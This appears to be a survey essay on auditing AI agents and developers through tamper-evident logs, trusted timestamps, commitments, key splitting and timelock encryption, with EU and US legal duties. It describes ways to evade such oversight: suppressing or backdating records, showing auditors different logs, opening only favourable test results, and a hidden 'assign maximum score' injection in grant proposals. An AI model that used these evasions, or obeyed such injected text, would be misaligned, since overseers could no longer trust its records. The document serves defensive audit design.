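*Mandato* (Racioppi, 2026) describes a checkpoint between an AI agent and its tools. The person or company responsible signs a mandate that lists which tools the agent may use, within what limits, for how long and on whose behalf. The checkpoint compares every tool call with the mandate and, without using a language model, allows the call, refers it to a human or blocks it.

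The checkpoint adds a record of each decision, including refusals, to a hash chain. The record identifies the mandate and shows the result of each test. At intervals, the checkpoint computes a Merkle root over the latest records and gets a trusted timestamp for it. Racioppi plans to use timestamping services with special status under EU law, whose stamps courts presume to be accurate.

The design is strongest in how it handles missing records. The tool servers accept connections only from the checkpoint, so an agent cannot reach them any other way. However, the chain and the timestamps cannot show that the servers refused all other connections, so someone independent has to check how the operator set them up. Racioppi therefore goes too far in concluding that an auditor can verify the log's completeness without trusting the operator. Racioppi does concede that a dishonest operator could suppress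 records before the next timestamp, and suggests shorter intervals or a second party that signs each checkpoint.

Mandato is still being built and has no results yet. To pass the planned tests, the checkpoint must add a delay of no more than 5% of a tool's median run time in 95% of automatically approved calls. The log must also contain every call that reached a tool, even when the testers deliberately restart parts of the system.

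### A grant decision that the hardware signs

A public agency that uses a language model to help score grant proposals has reason to keep its scoring rules secret, so that applicants can't tailor their proposals to the model. But a rejected applicant should be able to check that the agency followed its own rules. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) proposes combining a secure enclave with an append-only log.

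The agency first publishes a signed list of hashes for the approved model, scoring rules, prompt and software. When a proposal arrives, the system hashes the original file. It then removes and records any hidden text, which might contain instructions to the model such as "assign maximum score", and hashes the cleaned version. The enclave scores the cleaned proposal and signs a bundle containing the hashes, the score, a timestamp and the chip's report of the software it loaded. The agency adds the bundle to a log with Merkle-tree proofs.

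If the applicant appeals, the appeal board can check that the agency used the approved model and rules and that nobody changed the score afterwards. The applicant also has a copy of the proposal, so the board can verify at least the input without relying on the agency's word, by hashing that copy and comparing the hash with the bundle.

Bicakci notes that none of this makes the score fair, since a biased model can still produce valid records. The board also has to trust the chip's manufacturer, its firmware and the service that verifies its reports. An agency that maintains its own list of approved hashes has a conflict of interest, so Bicakci would prefer an independent body to keep it.

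A valid bundle also does not show how many times the agency scored the proposal. If the model's scores vary from run to run, the agency could score the proposal several times and log only the result it preferred. The design has not been implemented, and Bicakci gives no measurements of cost or speed.

### Can the developer alter the records?

Even if a developer "cannot alter the records", the records may be incomplete. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) describes a system in which nobody can modify, delete or reorder entries without detection, but its goals explicitly exclude completeness, so it does not guarantee that every event reaches the recorder. An outside root prevents only one of at least five ways a developer could mislead an auditor.

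| What the developer does | What helps | What the auditor has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Alters a record after lodging the root | a Merkle root or last hash that an outside party holds | the outside party and its clock |
| Leaves a record out | a second log that someone else writes | the second writer, and that no action can bypass it |
| Writes a false record at the start | a second log of both the model's messages and their effects | the second writer, and that it sees the relevant effect |
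| Runs a different model | surprise audits with proofs, or an enclave's signed report | the maker of the chip, and for surprise audits also that the provider cannot recognise the auditor |
| Shows different logs to different auditors | a comparison of the roots that each auditor received | a channel between auditors that the developer does not control |

An auditor needs much less evidence to prove a claim false than to prove it true. In Zhao's example, the firm uses an agent to email documents. It claims that a person approved every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm in March. For one such email, the agent's chat window logged a confirmation and the mail gateway logged the delivery, but the server that issues approvals has no approval for it. Because that server's log for the period is complete, this one email proves the claim false. For another email, the server's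 log for that hour was lost when the firm moved its data, so the auditor cannot tell whether the email was approved and should say which record is missing. To prove the claim true, she would need evidence that she has seen every email the claim covers, and an approval for each.

Customers can sometimes provide the second record. *Auditing Privacy in Multi-Tenant RAG under Account Collusion* (Burnat, 2026) covers services in which an AI system searches a company's documents before it answers. The provider keeps a Merkle tree of all queries, and users get a receipt for each one. The auditor checks that the queries on the receipts also appear in the tree. This check requires at least one honest user to hand over receipts, and it can't detect a missing query that nobody has a receipt for.

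The problem is harder when a company's list of its AI systems omits a whole system. *Verifiable AI Governance and Data Privacy Records* (Reilly, 2026), an individual's draft for an internet standard, would require the company to sign a statement of which parts of its business the list covers, how it looked for AI systems and what gaps it knows of. The statement would not reveal the missing system, but it would give an auditor a definite claim to check, for example against the company's payments to AI suppliers.

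Careful reading is a poor defence against false records. Dai and colleagues altered one item in each of 115 agent records and asked three AI models and a group of people to spot the changes. The model best at telling them apart flagged 49% of the altered records and 5% of the genuine ones. The people, by majority vote, flagged 37% and 10%. Another model flagged 85% of the altered records, but only because it flagged records too readily, including 42% of the genuine ones.

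Dai and colleagues got much better results with a second log, placed outside the harness, that recorded every message to and from the model, every program the agent started and every file that changed. A short program then looked for items that appeared in only one of the two logs. On 84 new runs, with the comparison rules fixed in advance, the program found 64 of 66 alterations and flagged no genuine record as containing false material.

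One harness falsely reported to both the model and the record that a failed test had passed. The messages in the second log then included the false report too, but the log had also recorded the test program's exit code, which exposed all 11 false results. Whatever writes the second log therefore has to monitor the agent's actions as well as its messages.

The second log also needs to be checked. Dai and colleagues retrieved the model provider's own copies of all 708 calls from those 84 runs, and every one matched the second log. This check is useful when one company runs the agent and another provides the model. It is much less useful when a developer such as Anthropic or OpenAI runs an agent on its own model, because the provider is then the party under suspicion. None of the 16 agent frameworks that Dai and colleagues examined keeps a record that an outsider can check without trusting the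 framework.

A developer can give different logs to different auditors. Suppose the developer in the four-record example prepares both versions at the start, then gives one auditor the "deleted" log (root 99) and another the "archived" log (root 92). Each log is consistent, and all its proofs verify. *Right to History* says consistency proofs guarantee that a log has not split in two, but they can do so only if the auditors have compared roots. Kao's proof has a similar limit. It rules out two different logs with the same last hash, but a developer could still keep two logs whose last hashes differ.

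The two auditors discover the deception as soon as they compare roots. RFC 9162, the 2021 specification for Certificate Transparency, expects users to make this comparison but does not define how. For a handful of AI auditors, an email would be enough. A developer could also publish each root publicly, but the auditors would then have to trust that the site shows everyone the same page.

### Proving one detail without showing the rest

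Logs of AI behaviour contain customers' questions, employees' names and trade secrets, so a developer may have good reasons not to hand them over. Hashing alone would not hide something as easy to guess as a customer's email address, so the developer needs to add a secret random number, called a salt in this setting, to each entry before hashing it, as the forecaster did with the prediction.

Reilly's draft applies this to each field of a record separately:

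c = H(n ‖ 0 ‖ s ‖ 0 ‖ v)

Here n is the name of the field, s is a fresh salt of at least 128 bits, v is the value, and the zeros separate the parts. Including the name stops anyone from presenting a commitment to one field as a commitment to another. The commitments for all the fields form a small Merkle tree, whose root goes into the log.

In the draft's example, a company uses an AI system to sort customer support requests. The public part of its record shows that the system handles personal data and that a human stays involved. A customer wants to know which regions the company processes this data in. The company sends the customer the values and salts for two fields, the processing regions and the outside firms that process the data, along with the hashes that connect these fields to the root. The other committed fields stay hidden. The company also names the customer in the response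 and signs it, so that if the response leaks, the company can tell whose copy it was.

Salts also help reconcile the right to have personal data erased with a log that nobody can change. The company destroys the value and its salt but keeps the commitment, so the rest of the log can still be verified and nobody can recover the value without the salt. Reilly warns that a value with few possibilities can still be guessed after erasure. This is true only if somebody has kept the salt, but a customer or auditor who received the field earlier may well have. Reilly also points out that no court or legislator has settled whether destroying the salt legally counts as erasure.

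The draft is for lists of AI systems and forbids companies from including prompts or answers, even as commitments. For logs of individual actions, Mandato uses hashes to hide sensitive details of tool calls, and *Agent Flight Recorder* encrypts the contents and lets the operator disclose one event at a time.

A log of commitments can still reveal information through the size and timing of its entries. In a medical log, an unusually large record may mean that the system handled a scan, so Kao makes every entry the same size. Reilly notes that a burst of entries about suspended systems may reveal an incident before the company announces it, and suggests adding entries in batches on a fixed schedule.

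### What the law requires

Europe's AI Act has the most direct rules on logs. The European Commission's *Article 12* requires a system to record events automatically, so that its operation can be traced to a degree that suits its purpose. The recorded events must help to identify risks and major changes to the system, and help its provider and users to monitor it. Article 12 lists specific contents only for logs of remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result.

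Providers must keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other laws provide otherwise, according to Springlex's *Article 19 Automatically generated logs* (2024). Article 26 places a similar duty on organisations that use a high-risk system. An auditor who comes once a year could therefore find half the year's logs deleted.

None of these articles requires tamper evidence or mentions hashes, signatures or copies held by an outside party, so a provider could keep its logs in an ordinary editable file. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to resist outsiders who try to change how they behave, but that does not stop a provider from changing its own log. If the provider or the user edits its copy of the log, the two copies may disagree, which would be a useful warning. But if both copies come from the same program, both will lack anything the program failed to record.

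Technical standards may eventually require more. The European Union postponed its rules for high-risk systems, which were due to apply from August 2026, partly because the standards were late. According to Zhao, two of the logging standards were close to completion in September 2026. A separate internet draft on the identity of AI agents requires audit records to be tamper-evident, but it is unfinished and creates no legal duty.

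The American state laws focus on what large developers publish and report. California's SB 53 requires them to publish and follow a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks (Public.Law, *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*). The framework must cover how the developer protects the weights of unreleased models (the numbers that make up a trained model) against unauthorised changes. SB 53 does not require this for logs. A developer that redacts a published document must keep the full text for five years, but does not have to lodge a hash of it with anyone.

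New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 both take effect on 1 January 2027. The RAISE Act requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 72 hours. SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. A developer can meet all these duties without keeping a tamper-evident log. An Illinois auditor might still ask for one, but can check old records against an outside root only if the developer was already lodging roots when it made those records.

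## Early leaks, late keys and unopened commitments in audits

With hourly anchoring, the developer can rewrite the record of a 14:05 deletion without detection until the outside party receives the next root at 15:00.

Racioppi's Mandato system anchors its log at intervals. Racioppi describes the log as tamper-evident but not tamper-proof within an interval. This overstates the protection against a dishonest operator, who can rebuild the chain before the next anchor and leave no evidence of tampering.

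Anchoring more often shortens the gap but requires more roots, 8,760 a year for hourly anchoring and 525,600 for anchoring every minute. Racioppi plans to measure this trade-off and lists the choice of interval as an open design question.

Frequent anchoring helps only if the log records events promptly. Software that the developer controls could wait until 16:30 to log the deletion and then date the entry 14:05. Racioppi suggests having a second party sign each checkpoint. That party must therefore see the records soon after the events and must not collude with the operator.

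### What a trusted timestamp proves

The outside party can be a time-stamping authority. Adams, Cain and colleagues (2001), in *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Time-Stamp Protocol (TSP)*, set out the standard procedure, usually known as RFC 3161:

1. The developer sends the authority a hash, and preferably a fresh random number.
2. The authority adds the time and a serial number, signs everything with a key that it uses only for timestamps, and returns the result, called a token.
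3. The developer checks the signature, the hash and the random number, which shows that nobody has replayed an old answer. It then stores the token with the log.

The authority receives only a hash of the log, so it learns nothing about the log. It must not examine the hash except to check its length, and it must not identify the requester in the token.

A timestamp token from 15:00 shows that the log existed by 15:00. It does not show that the agent deleted the files at 14:05, or that anyone wrote the entry then. The developer could have written it at 14:59, or that morning, before the agent had done anything. A photograph of a hostage with the day's newspaper cannot be older than the newspaper, but a timestamp alone sets no earliest time for the log.

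A token can also state how accurate its time is. If two authorities are each accurate to one second, the order of their tokens is certain only if their times are more than two seconds apart. The minute between the release of First Proof's key and OpenAI's answers would be ample, but a test that accepted answers up to the last second would need a margin.

Racioppi plans to use "qualified" EU timestamps. Under the EU's eIDAS regulation of 2014, courts presume that a qualified timestamp's date and time are correct and that the stamped data have not changed, unless someone shows otherwise. A court cannot reject an ordinary timestamp merely because it is not qualified, but the presumption does not apply to it. Both rules concern the time in the token, not the "14:05" in the log.

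*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/1929* (European Commission, 2025) names the technical standards that providers of qualified timestamps can follow. A draft of the main standard, from the European standards body ETSI (2025), requires a provider's clock to be accurate to within one second. It also requires the provider to protect the clock from tampering and to stop issuing timestamps if it detects that the clock is wrong.

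ETSI also describes an arrangement in which the customer keeps the time-stamping machine on its premises and the authority manages it remotely. An AI developer that did this would have the independent clock in its own building. The machine's protections might well be good enough, but an auditor would want to know about the arrangement. Adams and colleagues also allow an organisation to run an authority for its own internal use, but if a developer did so, an auditor could trust the timestamps no more than she trusts the developer.

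Evidence from an outside authority still depends on the authority's signing key, because a thief who has the key can put any date on a token. Adams and colleagues therefore advise against trusting any token signed with a stolen key, even one from before the theft, unless other evidence shows that it is genuine. They suggest that the authority keep a record of every token it issues, or that users get tokens from two authorities, so that a forger would need both keys or the help of both authorities.

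### When the test leaks before the commitment

Suppose an auditor publishes an encrypted test on 1 March, a developer commits to its model on 10 March, and the auditor releases the key on 12 March. If someone gave the developer the key on 5 March, the developer would have five days to prepare a model for those questions. The public record would not reveal the leak, because the hashes would still match, the key would still open the file and the timestamps would still be in the right order. The only possible sign would be a high score, which a good model would also get.

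The satellite clock rule has the same limit, since it catches late messages but not early keys. An early leak can do a lot of damage, as Luck and colleagues found for audit data that a company had seen in advance.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Recent Advances in Large Langauge Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination*, review ways to keep test questions out of training data and note that encryption stops protecting a test if the private key leaks. Some test authors also add a canary string, a unique marker that should appear nowhere else, to their files. An honest developer can search its training data for the string and remove the test. If a model reproduces the string, it was probably trained on the files. But a developer that wants to train on the test can delete the string first.

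An auditor can also search the training data for the questions afterwards. Exact matching misses reworded copies, and Chen and colleagues cite work in which small changes to the text defeated even advanced methods. The auditor needs access to the training data, which many developers keep private.

Preventing a leak is therefore much better than looking for one later. Drawing the questions after the developer has committed to its model prevents leaks, provided the developer cannot predict the draw. This is not possible with expert questions that take months to write, so their secrecy depends on the people who have seen them and on whoever holds the key.

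### When nobody opens the commitment

A commitment stops a developer from changing a record but does not force the developer to reveal it. After an accident, the developer could refuse to open the commitment or claim to have lost the random number needed to open it. An outsider could not easily tell whether the number was really lost. Galileo's receivers rarely face this problem because any satellite that sends OSNMA data can supply the key.

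One remedy is a financial penalty for failing to reveal. *TRUST* (Huang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a network of auditors who vote on whether the steps in an AI system's reasoning are sound. Each auditor puts down a deposit, then commits to a vote of "pass" or "fail" in the same way as the forecaster committed to her prediction. The auditors reveal their votes only when the time for commitments is over, so they can't copy one another. Anyone who commits but does not reveal loses the deposit for that round, which discourages auditors from dropping out once they see how the vote is going.

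The penalty works only if the deposit is worth more than what a participant gains by staying silent. This is plausible for the human experts in the proposal, whose checks cost between $1 and $10 each. It is much less plausible for a developer that could lose a lawsuit by revealing its log. Taking the deposit also does not recover the missing vote, and an auditor whose computer has failed loses the deposit too, because the program that runs the vote cannot distinguish an accident from a refusal.

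Escrow takes the decision to disclose away from the developer, but the escrow holder can leak the record or its key early, lose it, or refuse to release it, as the developer could. The developer can reduce these risks by splitting the key among several holders so that a certain number of them must cooperate to recover it. Huang and colleagues use this method to distribute the keys to an AI system's reasoning.

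Suppose the key is 7 and the developer wants any two of three holders to be able to recover it. It picks a straight line that passes through 7 when x is 0, such as

y = 7 + 4x

and gives the holders the points at x = 1, 2 and 3, where y is 11, 15 and 19. Any two points fix the line, so two holders can work out that it starts at 7. One point fits lines that start at any number, so a single holder learns nothing. Real schemes use enormous numbers and a different arithmetic, and a curve replaces the line if more than two holders have to cooperate.

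The number of holders needed affects both early leaks and refusals. With five holders:

| Holders needed to open the key | How many can leak it early by colluding | How many can block it by refusing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 5 | 1 |

If k of n holders must cooperate to reconstruct the key, any k of them can do so early, and any n − k + 1 can prevent it by refusing. A higher k makes leaks harder and refusals easier. The calculation assumes that the holders act independently, but five contractors of the same developer may not. In this simple version, the developer had the whole key before splitting it and may have kept a copy.

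### Timelock encryption

With timelock encryption, the person who encrypts a file chooses the date when it can first be opened. *tlock* (Gailly, Melissaris and Romailler, 2023) presents a practical version built on drand, a service run by a group of organisations called the League of Entropy. Drand signs a new round number at regular intervals, and each signature is the key to every file encrypted for that round.

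According to the developers' slides, which the IACR, an association of cryptographers, has published, a round lasts three seconds. A developer that wants to seal a transcript for 365 days therefore counts forward

365 × 24 × 60 × 60 / 3 = 10,512,000 rounds

and encrypts the transcript for that round with the network's public key. It does not have to tell the network that the file exists. When the round arrives, anyone with a copy of the encrypted file can use the published signature to open it. The developer cannot refuse or delay.

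drand (2023) announced support for timelock encryption on its main network that March. Each node, a computer in the network, holds a share of the secret key, and no member has the whole key. More than half of the nodes must contribute to a signature. The current network, quicknet, started with 18 organisations running 22 nodes, according to drand's *Timelock Encryption*. If enough of them conspired, they could compute all the future keys and open every sealed file early. That would take at least 12 of the original 22 nodes, but possibly fewer than 12 organisations, since some ran more than one node. They could do it in private, so this would be another early leak missing from the public record.

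The network also has to keep running until the opening date. Fastnet, the first drand network for these files, did not last long. The League voted to replace it because its signature function did not comply with the standard, as drand's *fastnet to be sunset* explains. The League gave users several months to move to quicknet, since an immediate shutdown would have cut them off.

A program can easily switch to a new network, but files already sealed using the old network still depend on it for their keys. If a file's opening date falls after the shutdown, its key will not appear unless the League makes special arrangements. Someone with the original contents has to encrypt them again for the new network. In an audit, that could be the developer, which would then have another chance to refuse.

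Timelock encryption also does not check what is in the file. A developer could seal the wrong transcript, and nobody would find out for a year. If an outside party already holds a hash of the correct transcript, the auditor can at least detect the switch when the file opens. Nobody can postpone the opening either, so the method is a poor choice for test questions that may still be dangerous by then.

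### Several commitments, one opened

The forecaster who published ten predictions and opened only the correct ones broke none of her commitments. A developer could do the same with test results. If a model passes a safety test one time in ten, the chance that it passes at least once in ten runs is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%

The developer could commit to every result as it came in and later open the pass.

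Private timestamps make it easy for a developer to hide results from an auditor. The developer could have ten results stamped and show the auditor only one token, which would still be valid. The tokens do not name the requester, and the standard does not require authorities to publish a list of the tokens they issue. A public list would reveal the other nine.

A reader can learn a lot from such a list. The table in Ramanujan Machine's *The Ramanujan Challenge* (2026) has 163 entries under 34 names, counting obvious variants of a name as one. Twenty of these entrants submitted more than one hash, and one submitted 26. Twelve entries arrived in the nine minutes before the deadline.

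Entrants may have had ordinary reasons for lodging several files, or for lodging them close to the deadline. The challenge had many formulas, so an entrant could send a separate file for each. Others may have corrected a mistake or improved a proof, and many people finish just before a deadline. The hashes do not show which formula a file is about or whether it replaces an earlier one. But because the list is public, a reader who sees one successful proof can also see how many other files the same entrant lodged, and can ask about them.

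The last line came nearly three minutes after the deadline, but the entrant may still have met it. The same name appears on four earlier lines, and the organisers also encouraged entrants to email their files, so they may already have had this one. The table does not show whether they accepted it. A private list would have let the organisers decide whether to accept the file without anyone else knowing the question had come up.

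A public list works best if it is the only way to submit a commitment and each participant uses one name. The Ramanujan table met neither condition. Entrants could send files by email alone and choose any name, so some entries show only initials and one is listed under "11". That is fine for an open mathematics contest, but an auditor of AI developers would need to know who submitted each hash and have a rule that the developer must open or explain every one.

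### Commitments that have to last for years

Galileo normally releases the key 30 seconds after the tag. If an auditor opens a commitment after a year, the delay is about a million times longer, and far more can go wrong in that time.

The simplest failure is losing the random number or the original data, because a commitment can't be opened without both. The AI Act requires logs to be kept for at least six months, so an auditor who comes once a year could find hashes that nobody can open.

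Timestamps also become harder to check over time. An auditor needs the certificate showing that the signing key belongs to the authority, and must confirm that the certificate hasn't been revoked. ETSI warns that this usually becomes impossible after the certificate expires, because its issuer stops publishing revocation information. In ETSI's example, the authority uses each signing key for one year and the certificate lasts for four, so each timestamp is easy to check for three to four years.

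ETSI requires a timestamping authority that shuts down to destroy its keys and revoke its certificates. Under Adams and colleagues' rules, its old timestamps stay valid if the revocation notice gives a harmless reason, such as closure. If the notice gives no reason, all of them count as invalid. An auditor could therefore lose years of evidence if the authority leaves out the reason.

Cryptographic methods also weaken with age. Adams and colleagues gave SHA-1 and MD5 as examples of hash functions in 2001, and researchers have since found collisions in both, meaning two different inputs with the same hash. A developer that can produce collisions can prepare two versions of a log, submit their shared hash, and decide later which version to open. It has to prepare both versions before submitting the hash, so a commitment made before anyone could find collisions is still reliable, provided the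 auditor can prove its age. That proof fails if the timestamp's signature can now be forged too.

The published remedy is to timestamp the timestamp. Take a log from 2026 that somebody may need to check in 2036:

1. In 2026, an authority stamps the log's hash.
2. In 2029, while the first timestamp is still good, the log's keeper gets a second one that covers it. If the old hash function is getting weak, the new timestamp also has to cover the original log, with a stronger function.
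3. The keeper does this again before each new timestamp expires. With certificates like those in ETSI's example, ten years takes two or three renewals.
4. In 2036, the auditor checks the latest timestamp in the ordinary way. She then checks that each earlier one was still valid when the next one covered it.

For the last step, the keeper has to save the old revocation lists along with the timestamps. If authentic copies are not available, Adams and colleagues recommend having the token notarised instead. ETSI mentions secure storage as another option, but this again requires trusting whoever runs the store.

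Renewing a timestamp works only if it is done before the signature method is broken. After that, anyone can forge an old timestamp, and a new one shows only that the old one, real or forged, existed on the day of renewal. A developer that keeps the only copy could let inconvenient evidence lapse by not renewing its timestamp, so the auditor should keep her own copies and renew them herself.

European rules support some of this work. The Commission's 2025 regulation requires providers that follow its standards to choose algorithms, key lengths and expiry dates that comply with an agreed list published by the EU's cybersecurity agency. eIDAS provides for services that keep electronic signatures and seals trustworthy after their technology has aged. EU rules for qualified electronic archives call for qualified services when an archive timestamps its event records.

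Renewing a log's timestamp can preserve evidence of the log's date and integrity, but it can't protect the secrecy of an encrypted file that other people have already copied. drand warns that a capable quantum computer could break its encryption. If one is built before a file's opening date, anyone with a copy could read the file early.
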